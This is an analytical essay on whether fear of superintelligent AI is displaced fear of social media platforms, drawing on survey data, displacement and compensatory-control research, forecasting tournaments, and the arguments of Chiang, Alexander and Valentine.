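Some of that gap is probably due to age. In Greece, 18% of adults under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over, and young people spend more time online. Pew Research Center's percentages don't separate the effect of age from that of time online. Someone who is constantly online may also be answering work emails rather than using a platform. And a person who dislikes the use of AI in job interviews may have no fear of extinction.

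*Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* addresses one of these problems by asking about social media specifically. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,110 people in two waves. Social media use predicted more favourable attitudes towards algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars, because heavier users tended to think these technologies were fairer and less threatening. None of the three is much like superintelligence, but the result is again evidence against the premise.

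*The darker side of positive AI attitudes* (Montag and Elhai, 2025) comes closest to testing whether the people who fear AI most are the most affected by platforms. It used a standard questionnaire to measure problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction, among 956 social media users, and also measured their attitudes to AI. According to PsyPost, participants responded to statements such as "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", along with more hopeful ones. People with more positive attitudes to AI had more problematic social media use.

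The same data offer some support for the premise. Among men, fear of AI was also associated with problematic use, though Montag told PsyPost that the associations were mild. Problematic use can go with both liking AI and fearing it because people can do both at once. In Pew's median country, 42% were equally concerned and excited about AI.

Studies of students give mixed results. *Artificial intelligence in veterinary education* finds a weak correlation between daily social media use and a positive attitude to AI among students in Spain and Portugal (0.157 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). *The Relationship between Nursing Students’ Smart Devices Addiction and Their Perception* finds that students with higher scores for smartphone addiction felt more discomfort and insecurity about technology.

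The strongest result in favour of the premise comes from *Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,108 students at one university in Fujian. It measured how exhausted social media left them by asking about difficulty relaxing, poor concentration and lack of energy. This fatigue had a correlation of 0.662 with AI anxiety, which is very high for a survey of this kind.

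Fourteen of the 21 questions about AI anxiety were about learning to use AI or losing work to it, and only three were about the nature of AI systems themselves, such as their growing autonomy. So the students may mostly have been worried about their careers. Part of the correlation may also come from the question format. Students answered both sets of questions by rating how strongly they agreed with a series of complaints, and a person who tends to agree with complaints will score highly on both. Depressive symptoms, which the survey measured by how often people had them, correlated much less with fatigue (0.284) and with AI anxiety (0.327). Wu and colleagues accept that a general tendency towards negative feelings could explain some of the pattern.

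Still, this result deserves some weight. Exhaustion from social media is arguably closer than hours online to what critics mean by "affected", since they may not be thinking of someone who enjoys scrolling all day. But critics who rely on this result should say that their claim is about people whom platforms exhaust, which is narrower than a claim about heavy users.

There seem to be no published figures on the screen time of AI safety researchers or LessWrong readers. Surveys of the general public can't fill this gap, because the AI safety community is too small for its members' use of platforms to change a national poll.

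### Other reasons for a correlation

Even if a better survey found that heavy users of platforms are more likely to fear AI, the reason might simply be that anxious people are more likely both to use platforms heavily and to fear AI.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are anxious. Of the anxious people, 60% are heavy platform users and 50% fear AI. Of the other 800, 25% are heavy platform users and 15% fear AI. Within each of these two groups, platform use and fear of AI are unrelated.

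| | People | Number who fear AI | Share who fear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, heavy users | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Anxious, lighter users | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Not anxious, heavy users | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Not anxious, lighter users | 600 | 90 | 15% |

Of the 320 heavy users, 90 (28%) fear AI, compared with 130 of the 680 lighter users (19%). Heavy users are almost 50% more likely to fear AI, but only because more of them are anxious people, who make up more than a third of heavy users and about an eighth of lighter users. Among anxious people, heavy and lighter users are equally likely to fear AI, and the same is true among calm people.

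In the same example, anxiety has a correlation of 0.30 with heavy use and 0.34 with fear of AI. If heavy use and fear of AI are related only through anxiety, the correlation between them is the product of those two, 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10.

Published figures are close to these. *Problematic Social Media Use in Adolescents and Young Adults* pools nine studies and finds a correlation of 0.348 between problematic use and anxiety. *A link between problematic social media use and mental health in Greece*, with 1,033 participants, also finds an association between the two, in men and women and across generations. For the link between general anxiety and fear of AI, a rough substitute is the correlation of 0.327 that Wu and colleagues found between AI anxiety and depressive symptoms, since they didn't measure general anxiety. The product of 0.348 and 0.327 is about 0.11, so general anxiety alone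 could explain a correlation of 0.1 between problematic use and fear of AI. A correlation of 0.662 would need some further explanation, and the format of the questions might account for part of it.

Anxiety may also lead people to scroll more. *‘I cannot see ahead’*, a study of adults who survived the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, finds that more distressed people did more doomscrolling (compulsively reading bad news online). The earthquakes gave these people a reason for distress that had nothing to do with social media. But the study also cites research from the pandemic in which doomscrolling predicted distress, so each may increase the other.

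Another possibility is that heavy users see more of the frightening material about AI that platforms spread. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites research in which people who paid more attention to content about AI saw greater economic risks from AI, such as losing their jobs. It suggests that this could work like Pavlov's conditioning, where people who see "AI" next to job losses and cyberattacks often enough come to feel uneasy at the mention of AI itself. If that is what happened to the woman with the phone, the platform caused her fear without any displacement.

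Fast Company Middle East claims that feeds spread executives' gloomiest remarks on a large scale, without the context. Its main evidence is a survey by Narravance, a company that looks for threats on social media. After reading bleak accounts of unemployment caused by AI, 17.5% of the American adults surveyed said that violence against Elon Musk was justified. The article mentions no comparison group that hadn't read the accounts. In March 2025, when anger at Musk's government job was high, Narravance had found nearly 32% saying that his assassination would be justified. It's therefore hard to tell how much the reading affected the answers.

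Feeds also carry plenty of enthusiasm about AI. Poushter and colleagues report that in every country surveyed, people who are online almost constantly have heard more about AI than other adults. In Poland, 68% of them had heard a lot, compared with 26% of other adults. In many countries, people who had heard a lot were also more likely to be mainly excited. A system that ranks posts by likes and replies can promote an impressive demonstration as easily as a warning, and nobody seems to have measured which the average user sees more often.

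People who work with technology may know more about both AI and platforms. A programmer who has built a recommender system and read papers on AI safety could use platforms heavily and worry about both platforms and AI because of her work. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent was 5%. The respondents' knowledge of the field is at least as plausible a reason for this substantial estimate as their own use of platforms.

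Knowledge doesn't always increase fear, though. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, AI users were slightly more anxious about AI than non-users, but people who felt confident with technology were less anxious.

A survey could separate these explanations fairly cheaply by measuring platform use, general anxiety, technical knowledge and the amount of AI content people see. An experiment would be better. Researchers could pay people to leave their feeds for six weeks, as the economists did, and ask them about AI before and after. If their fear fell, platforms were contributing to it. A second group could keep their feeds with only the posts about AI removed. If their fear fell just as much, the posts were probably responsible, and little of the drop would be left for the theory that people displace a more general unease onto AI to explain.

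### Superforecasters as a counterexample

In the discussion of the 2022 LessWrong post, one commenter cited superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, as weak evidence against the post's claim that online culture makes it hard to think clearly. The commenter said that superforecasters read more news than most people, and so spend a lot of time online, yet their judgement seems to be fine.

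The same people also tend not to expect an AI catastrophe. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on global risks. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

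In a follow-up that the institute published in 2024, a small group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading about AI risk and discussing it with people who were very worried about it. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%. So seeing a lot of alarming material about AI doesn't frighten everybody, at least when they have time to argue about it.

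Superforecasters are a weaker counterexample to the premise than they seem. Nobody has published their screen time. A person who reads six newspapers online every morning to improve a forecast is choosing what to read, and may spend less time on ranked feeds than the average teenager. A low probability estimate also doesn't rule out anxiety. Even if superforecasters are calm and read heavily online, one such group is compatible with a general tendency.

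The LessWrong post gives another answer. Superforecasters make predictions that turn out right or wrong, which exposes their mistakes even if they spend too long online, just as a basketball player who spends too long online can still see whether the ball went in. Astrologers can remain muddled because their predictions are too vague to be proven wrong.

That's sensible, but nobody gets feedback on forecasts of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters did badly on shorter-term questions about AI whose answers are now known. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early predictions. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI achieved one that July. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had on average given the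 actual results a probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, were further off. This makes it harder to treat their low estimates of extinction risk as the clear-headed ones and to explain the experts' higher estimates by their media habits. It doesn't prove that the worried experts are right about 2100, because the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of extinction.

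## How fear can move from one object to another

Even if heavy platform users were found to fear AI more than other people do, critics would still have to explain how a video feed could make someone afraid of a machine that nobody has built. Their usual answer is displacement, an idea known largely through Freud's case study of a young boy who was afraid of horses.

### Little Hans

In January 1908 a four-year-old in Vienna became so frightened of horses that he didn't want to leave the house. His father, a follower of Sigmund Freud, treated him at home and reported to Freud by letter. Freud published the case in *Analysis of a Phobia in a Five-Year-Old Boy* (1909), calling the boy Little Hans. According to Simply Psychology's *Little Hans Case Study*, Hans was most afraid of white horses with blinkers and black around the mouth, and his father connected these features with his own glasses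 and moustache.

Freud thought that Hans wanted his mother to himself and feared that his father would punish him for it. But Hans also loved his father and had to live with him, so, in Freud's account, he unconsciously came to fear horses instead. Freud returned to the case in 1926 and added that this helped Hans because he could avoid horses by staying indoors, while he couldn't avoid his father.

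In this sense, fear is displaced when something stops a person from feeling it towards its real source, and it moves to another object without the person noticing. Being afraid of the wrong thing isn't enough. If the woman with the phone has compared her video app with superintelligence and misjudged which is more dangerous, she has made a mistake, but she hasn't displaced her fear.

In 1960 Joseph Wolpe and Stanley Rachman, who studied how people learn fears, offered a simpler explanation for Hans's fear of horses. Hans had seen a horse fall down in the street while pulling a bus, and he thought it was dead. They argued that frights like this one were enough to make him afraid of horses.

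The evidence for any deeper explanation came almost entirely from the boy's father. Blum explains in *Little Hans* that this once seemed a strength, because nobody could accuse Freud of planting the boy's answers. But Freud described the parents as among his "closest adherents", and a father who believed the theory could have planted answers too. Hans's mother, not his father, had also threatened to have a doctor cut off his penis, so a fear of her would explain his fear of horses about as well as a fear of his father would.

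If the true source of a fear can be hidden, several possible sources usually fit. When a woman says she is afraid of AI, anyone who claims she is really afraid of her social media feed needs a reason to think the source is the feed rather than her job, her health or, most obviously, AI itself.

### Displacement and similar processes

Suppose a man has found a lump and has to wait two weeks for the biopsy result. If he hardly thinks about the lump but becomes terrified of a flight he has booked, though flying never bothered him before, he is displacing his fear. If he keeps telling friends how frightened his wife is, when she is fairly calm, he is projecting it. If he insists that the lump is a cyst and throws away the hospital's letters, he is in denial, and his fear hasn't moved to a new object.

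Distraction is more ordinary than a transfer of fear. A man worried about a lump forgets it for ninety minutes while he watches a football match, but at the final whistle he is as afraid of it as before. The distraction hypothesis about AI requires only that attention shift in this way.

In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick coined the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a man finds a lump, and a friend asks him how likely it is to be cancer. He has no idea, but he knows how scared he is, so he says eighty per cent.

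In a survey, the effect of a bad mood could easily be mistaken for displacement. Someone who has been scrolling unhappily all evening may let her mood influence her answer to a question about human extinction, making her estimate too high. But she is still just as annoyed with the app, and she can still see what it does to her. She might even lower her estimate if someone asked her where it came from.

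### Evidence from anger

Psychologists have tested displacement mostly on anger. *Too Calloused To Care*, a 2015 paper, uses "displaced aggression" to mean harming an innocent person, typically because the aggressor can't hit back at whoever provoked them. *Disrupting the Chain of Displaced Aggression*, by Lagios, Restubog and colleagues, dates the first empirical article on the subject to 1948. That year, Neal Miller described training rats to fight each other. When he left a trained rat alone with a doll, it attacked the doll.

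In a typical experiment on people, a researcher insults the participants' work on a puzzle, then lets them evaluate another person who has done little or nothing to annoy them. In 2000, Amy Marcus-Newhall and three colleagues pooled the results of these experiments. On average, provoked people were harsher to the other person by 0.54 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The effect was larger when the other person resembled the provoker. It was smaller when the provocation was severe, perhaps because the other person then seemed mild by comparison.

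The finding about resemblance gives the critics some support. If a feed and a superintelligence are similar kinds of thing, as the critics say, then either one is a natural substitute target for a person's anger at the other.

People displace anger when retaliating would be risky, as it would be for an employee with a rude boss. Fear is different, because nothing comparable stops the woman from being afraid of her phone. She may plausibly enjoy the app too much, or depend on it too heavily, to see it as a threat, but the experiments on anger don't test this.

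Research on emotion and risk also links anger with certainty and a sense of control, and fear with uncertainty and a lack of control. An angry person can snap at a waiter without forming a new belief about the waiter. A person who fears superintelligence for months has to believe that it might one day exist and do harm. An experiment in which someone is rude for ten minutes provides little evidence about how people come to hold such beliefs.

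The best-established way for fear to spread is generalisation. If a person gets an electric shock whenever a certain tone sounds, similar tones will also make her tense, but she will react less to tones that are less similar and will normally stay most afraid of the original. If fear of feeds generalised to AI, people who feared AI would be at least as worried about their feeds, but critics complain that they aren't worried enough about them.

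### Why people might prefer an enemy

The research closest to the critics' claim is about enemies. *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) starts from the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea that people find it hard to live with the thought of hazards nobody can fully control, such as diseases and accidents. A powerful enemy is unpleasant too, but people can watch him, avoid him and perhaps beat him. If this is right, people who feel they have little control will exaggerate what their enemies can do.

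One of the four studies took place at the University of Kansas during the 2008 presidential campaign. According to Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy*, half of the students considered statements about disease and their job prospects, such as "I have control over whether I am exposed to a disease", while the others considered trivial things, such as how much television they watched. All of them then said how strongly they believed the other side was manipulating voting machines to steal the election. The students in the first group believed it more strongly.

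In another study, a reminder of hazards led people to see a personal enemy as more influential only if they generally felt low in control. In a third, some students read an essay saying that the government was well equipped for the recession and that crime was falling, while others read that the government was incompetent and crime was rising. They then judged whether a friend, an enemy or chance had probably caused various events in their lives. A threat to their sense of control led students who had read the bleaker essay to blame the enemy more, while those who had read the reassuring one saw the government as more powerful instead.

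The last study in *Searching for the root of all evil*, by Sullivan, Landau and colleagues, tested whether having an enemy helps people feel in control. After a threat to their sense of control, some participants read that al-Qaeda was mysterious, while others read that it was weak or that its powers were well understood. Those who read that it was mysterious felt more in control of their own lives. The paper explains that they saw less random danger ahead because they could attribute many kinds of risk to one enemy.

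Superintelligence fits this description fairly well, since it's a single, extremely powerful agent and nobody knows exactly what it could do. Someone who vaguely senses that software is running her life might find it easier to think about one machine with a plan than about thousands of small decisions by ranking systems.

But Sullivan and colleagues measured how much influence people attributed to an enemy, not how much they feared it. And the enemy is supposed to make people feel better, so if the theory applied to the woman with the phone, thinking about superintelligence should have helped her get to sleep. The people most worried about AI often say that nobody would be able to control it, which makes it a strange source of a sense of control. Motro and Sullivan later proposed, in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, that the effect on feelings of control also depends on anger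 towards the enemy. If they're right, an enemy that people dread but aren't angry at may do little to help them feel in control.

### Whether the results hold up

No large replication of the enemyship experiments appears to exist. They are part of wider research on compensatory control, the idea that people who feel a loss of control look for order or power elsewhere. Several results from that research have not held up.

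In a well-known 2008 experiment with nine people in each group, those who recalled an event they couldn't control expressed a stronger belief in a God who controls events. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), including Aaron Kay, who led the original study, repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*. On a seven-point scale, the Dutch averaged 2.55 after recalling an event outside their control and 2.76 after recalling one they had controlled. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The results fitted "no effect" better than the predicted effect, by a factor of about five in the Netherlands and eleven in the United States.

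The problem may lie partly in the exercise. Participants recalled events they had little control over, but this didn't change how much control they felt they had over their lives. The instructions also asked for pleasant memories, and recalling good luck isn't very threatening.

That excuse doesn't apply to the first of six online studies in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* by Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020). The exercise did lower people's sense of control, from 2.96 to 2.64 on a four-point scale, compared with people who described their dinner. Yet their belief in conspiracies was no higher, averaging 3.66 out of 7 against 3.99 for the dinner group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the six studies found that threatening people's control made them believe more in conspiracies. Stojanov and colleagues suggest that because secret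 plotters are malevolent, believing in them is an unattractive way to restore a sense of order when easier and more respectable ways are available. By the same reasoning, fearing superintelligence would also be an unattractive way to restore it.

A preregistered experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Zeitzoff, quoted in Gelman (2018), also found no effect. In *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) combined the published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of −0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The predicted effect appeared more often when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about conspiracies in general. The Kansas result may therefore still be real, since it concerned a specific theory about a plot to rig one election.

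Events outside the laboratory may also have stronger effects than a writing exercise. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, found that belief in conspiracies rose among people on the losing side of a referendum, and that belief in conspiracies about the weather rose among tornado victims. Changes in how much control people felt predicted changes in the beliefs about weather. Losing an hour's sleep to an app every night probably reduces a person's sense of control more than a writing exercise does, but less than losing a house to a tornado.

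Becker's ideas also led to terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by clinging to their culture's values and disliking anyone who attacks those values. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about dental pain. The theory's first step, that writing about death brings death-related thoughts to mind, seems sound. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, used this exercise in 22 labs and found that people who had written about death were more likely to produce death-related words afterwards, for example by completing "COFF_ _" as "coffin" rather than "coffee".

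The evidence that thoughts of death change people's attitudes is much weaker. In the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, 21 labs with more than 2,000 participants tested whether thinking about death made Americans more hostile to a critic of the United States and warmer to an admirer. The effect was 0.07 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined at least 643 studies and concluded that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious. They advise researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, which would take nearly 120 people per group to detect reliably, whereas the first experiment in the field had 32 people in total. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the same review, saying it may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

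Even a robust effect would support the critics only indirectly, because disliking someone who insults your country is very different from fearing a machine. But these replications are a reason to rely less on the general idea that a threat in one area changes people's beliefs about something unrelated. This may happen, but experimenters have had great trouble producing it reliably.

### What displacement predicts

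If fear of AI is displaced fear of platforms, we should expect people to worry less about platforms than they have reason to, and more about AI than their own evidence about it would lead them to. We should also expect their fear of AI to fall if the platforms were taken away.

The prediction about platforms is the hardest to test because it requires a judgment about how much worry platforms deserve. The experiments on ranking mostly found small effects, so a person who isn't worried about her feed could be right. Researchers could avoid this problem by using what people report about themselves. If a woman says that she loses an hour's sleep a night to an app and regrets it, but still rates the app as harmless, her rating needs explaining. Displacement would predict that people like her are unusually afraid of AI.

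If the platform is the real source of someone's fear of AI, the theory also predicts that persuading them AI is safe won't help for long, because the source is still there and the fear will move to another object. Psychoanalysts made the same prediction about phobias, warning that curing a fear of horses without treating its cause would only produce a new symptom. Since the 1950s, behaviour therapists have treated phobias directly by bringing people gradually closer to what they fear, and new symptoms have generally not appeared. This is some of the most relevant evidence on displaced fear, and it goes against the theory.

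Other explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could separate them.

| How feeds and fear of AI might be linked | Worry about platforms | Fear of AI after leaving the feeds | Fear of AI after learning what the feed does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Low for the harm people report | Falls | Falls |
| Generalisation | High | Changes little at first | Rises |
| Frightening posts about AI | No particular level | Falls | Changes little |
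| General anxiety | High | Changes little | Changes little |

The main test is the six-week experiment suggested earlier, in which researchers would pay a random half of the participants to leave all their feeds, not just one app. Attribute substitution might change how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, and displacement should certainly change how often they lie awake over it, so the researchers should ask about the two separately. They should also ask about an unrelated fear, such as nuclear war. If that fear fell as much as fear of AI, leaving the feeds would have made people calmer in general, without showing any special connection with AI.

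Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 2 × (2.8 / *d*)² people. A difference of 0.2 would require about 390 per group. But leaving Facebook reduced anxiety by only about 0.03, so the effect on fear of AI could easily be as small as 0.05, which would require about 6,300 per group. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones would reduce that to about 3,200 if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7.

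A cheaper experiment would follow Freud more closely. He thought Hans recovered because his father helped him understand what he was really afraid of. Researchers could show a random half of the participants how their own feeds rank posts, what the platforms have learned about them and how much time they have spent on their feeds. If the displacement account is right, these participants should worry more about their feeds and less about AI. If fear generalises, they should worry more about both. The finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis also predicts less worry about AI, so a fall alone wouldn't prove displacement, but a rise would be strong evidence against it.

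### Which way the fear might move

There are good reasons why people might fear a superintelligence more easily than a ranking system. In stories, a superintelligence has a goal, makes plans and attacks on a particular day, whereas a ranking system multiplies probabilities by weights and does harm by making people's evenings slightly worse. People have also seen murderous computers in films for more than fifty years, but there has been no successful horror film about a ranking system.

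A fear of something vivid, such as sharks, need not be a displaced fear of something else. If superintelligence is frightening because it's easy to picture, that alone may explain why people fear it more than their social media feeds. Platforms also have chief executives who are famous, rich and widely disliked, so anyone who wanted an enemy to blame for a vague unease about technology could blame them instead of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

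That suggests the opposite possibility, that the fear starts with the future and moves to the platform. A father who can't bear to think about what AI will do to his daughter's job prospects, or to the world she'll grow old in, may argue with her every night about screen time instead. He can at least picture that problem, and he can take her phone away. In Freud's terms this is a better exchange than the one the critics describe, because it replaces something he can't avoid with something he can.

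Some experimental evidence supports a move in this direction, though it concerns the climate. *Searching for the root of all evil* describes studies in which some participants read that scientists poorly understood the causes of climate change. Those who then read about oil companies felt more in control of their lives than those who read about the Amish, who couldn't plausibly be responsible. In another study, students read that their own generation was to blame. Being offered the oil companies as a culprit made them feel less guilty and less willing to act on the problem themselves.

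Oil companies are a convenient target for people worried about climate change and also bear some responsibility for it, and platforms can likewise be both convenient to blame and at fault. Still, if people can turn a vast, confusing threat into a grievance against a familiar industry, a critic of AI safety might be redirecting a fear of AI toward platforms. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who become convinced that advanced AI is safe, or a century away, also become less angry about their social media feeds.

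## The claim that fear of AI is displaced, and the replies

Psychologists have had trouble getting a threat in one area to change people's beliefs about another, but the writers who think this has happened with AI rarely rely on experiments. Ted Chiang offers no measurements and argues from a resemblance between companies and imagined machines. He traces the fear to the way technology companies behave. A LessWrong contributor who writes as Valentine, and who also wrote the 2022 post about an AI takeoff running on human minds, has no measurements either and argues mostly from his own experience. He traces the fear to pain that people carried long before they heard of AI, so his explanation leaves out platforms.

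### Chiang on Silicon Valley

Chiang's 2017 essay begins with an example Elon Musk gave to Vanity Fair. An AI told to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and eventually destroys civilisation to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang thought most people would find this absurd and wondered why so many technologists didn't. He argued that they already work for start-ups that behave similarly, trying to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors regardless of the harm to anyone else. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

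Chiang argues that the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight, the psychologist's word for recognising one's own condition. Most adults sometimes stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people who run a corporation can do this too, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Chiang concludes that billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" by imagining a superior mind that will stop at nothing.

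Chiang claims that the fear is a form of projection. He considered and rejected the more cynical explanation that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from the sale of their data. He argued that if this were the plan, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang thought the fears were "probably genuine", so he disagrees with the later critics who call them a smokescreen.

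He also thought the fears were mistaken, but gave only brief reasons. He wrote that a superintelligence could take almost any form, including a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems, and that the program that had just become the world's best Go player was no use for cooking eggs. Both arguments are about machines, so whether they are right doesn't depend on what billionaires are like.

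The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied the following month in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that a corporation and a badly designed AI would both pursue one target and ignore most of what people value, as evolution does. But he couldn't see how this resemblance made the AI less likely. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, and nobody concludes from this that fusion plants are impossible.

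Alexander also distrusted the diagnosis. In his practice, he avoids concluding that patients are projecting unless he knows them very well. He has seen amateurs hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and then be shocked to learn that the husband was abusing them. To show how easy such diagnoses are to invent, he made one up about black holes, which are real. In it, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was himself a superstar who helped science departments suck up money that should have gone to the humanities.

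Alexander's most damaging reply was that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. Nick Bostrom was at Oxford, Eliezer Yudkowsky was, he thought, living in Chicago, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took up the idea before the tycoons did. A theory about the guilty conscience of start-up founders can't explain why a philosopher in Oxford was worried, though it might still explain why the idea became so popular among founders once they heard it.

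Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI to introduce the subject. They were largely right about Chiang's purpose, since he ends by asking companies to behave better than the machines they fear, but he also denies that AI is a threat. Another reader complained that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang on AI itself. Alexander replied that he would if Chiang ever made an argument about it.

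Chiang later offered a broader version. *Ted Chiang*, a blog post about his appearance on Ezra Klein's podcast, quotes him saying that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism", and in particular about how it will use technology against people. This version doesn't depend on claims about billionaires or unconscious motives. A translator who is afraid of losing her job to AI might readily agree that she is really afraid of her employer. The argument fits the fear of extinction less well, because a machine that nobody controls would be as bad for shareholders as for everyone else.

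### Fear as an addiction

In the second of his 2022 posts, Valentine compared dread of AI to alcoholism. He described an alcoholic as someone who drinks to numb a feeling he can't bear, and who drinks again whenever it returns because drinking doesn't deal with the cause. Valentine thought many people on LessWrong used intense thinking about the end of the world in the same way. These thoughts are frightening, he argued, but they distract from something worse, and they are hard to stop because they might be true. He had been through this himself in 2015 and 2016 and had come close to severe depression and suicide.

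Valentine spoke of projecting an inner hell onto the world, but most of what he described is what Freud would call displacement, in which a person attaches an old pain to a new object. His explanation of why that object is AI does resemble projection. He thought the people he was describing were very clever and that their own minds had run out of control, so a runaway intelligence looked like a threat to them. If the woman with the phone has this kind of pain, she might have found something else to dread even if her video app had shown her only football.

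He gave readers a rule for recognising the problem. A pounding heart prepares the body for the next few minutes, so if nothing a person does in that time will affect their survival, their body is reacting to a danger that isn't present. His remedy was to notice each time the thoughts about AI return, pause, and feel the fear in the body until the thinking is no longer needed as a distraction. He said several times that AI risk might be real, but he believed that people who tried to reduce it in this state would make it worse.

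One reader objected to the rule by describing a man in a locked room who will die of thirst in a few days unless he gets out. The lock has a five-digit code, and at one guess a second he needs almost 28 hours to try all 100,000 combinations. No particular minute matters, yet he has an excellent reason to hurry. Another reader agreed, but replied that panicking won't help him enter numbers. That seems right, but it reduces the rule to sensible advice about panic, which has no bearing on whether the man is in danger.

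### What readers said about themselves

Several readers recognised themselves in the post. One said that it described how they used to operate and that the advice would have been tremendously good for them, but that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had spent a lot of time brooding on AI strategy as an escape, and said that learning to stop was an important step towards making progress on the problem. If their belief in the danger had depended on the old pain, it should have faded when they dealt with that pain, but it didn't. These are only a few people who chose to comment, but the theory is about people like them, so their reports have some value as evidence.

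Other readers found nothing familiar in it. One said that their inner experience wasn't like this, "not even a little", and that they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Another worried that they weren't frightened enough and might only be pretending to believe in the danger. To find out, they tried picturing the end of the world, and felt something like calm sadness. Valentine could reply that people hide this kind of pain from themselves, since he wrote that the mind often conceals it. But if panic and calm are both signs of hidden pain, nobody can test the theory by asking people how they feel.

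A reader who had found it useful to pay attention to bodily reactions objected to the framing of people as either drunk or sober. The reader argued that people can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their emotions, and that almost all the important work in history was probably done that way. Valentine answered that he meant one specific pattern, not every old emotional wound. He still saw "basically no point" in anyone working on AI risk before they had undone that pattern or at least learned to control it.

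Another reader said the post would have been very valuable if Valentine had claimed only that some people's terror of AI has roots elsewhere, and had helped readers find out whether theirs did. Instead, he claimed that anyone terrified by the apocalypse must be living in an illusion. That would matter a great deal if it were true, but Valentine gave no evidence that what happened to him happens to everyone. The narrower claim is easy to believe, and it barely weakens the case for AI risk.

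Another complaint was that the argument works on anything. Someone could tell a Red Sox fan that he is addicted to suffering and that his body is signaling him to stop, then treat any disagreement as a symptom of the addiction. Because the argument can dismiss every concern equally well, it doesn't help identify the misplaced ones.

The best example of displacement in the discussion concerns fear about the environment. One commenter knew two people whose thoughts about the environment spiralled into dread, and suspected that they really had an anxiety disorder or something like it. By the commenter's account, they would wonder why they felt terrible when their lives were going quite well, and instead of calling a friend or seeing a doctor, they would decide it was because humanity was about to destroy the planet. This let them think of themselves as caring and well-adjusted, but it also meant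 that every bad news story made them feel worse. The commenter added that the environment is a real problem, just not the one these two were suffering from. That distinction seems sensible, since their anxiety gives no reason to revise a forecast of sea levels.

### An infant that nobody holds

Valentine returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He wrote that his parents had grown up with warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and had since lived through alarms about overpopulation, the millennium bug and the end of the Mayan calendar. They came to respond to new prophecies with roughly "this again". His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths turn a plausible problem into the end of the world.

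Valentine suggested that the fear came from a trauma before the child could speak. In his account, a baby whose mother doesn't hold it has no concept of mothers or time, so it can only learn that reality is horrifying. The adult doesn't remember this and can only cry for help by describing the world as horrifying. Other people's agreement brings some relief, but it doesn't replace being held, so the next description has to be worse. He compared the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

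This is more tentative than the 2022 post. Valentine offered the trauma only as an example of what might be going on. In the comments he put the chance that AI risk is nothing but projection at "close to zero", and his best guess was that the community exaggerates a real danger. The exaggeration would still matter, because frightened people may choose bad plans. He thought the community had spent two decades scaring people into action, and that the results included exhaustion, dishonesty and possibly faster AI development.

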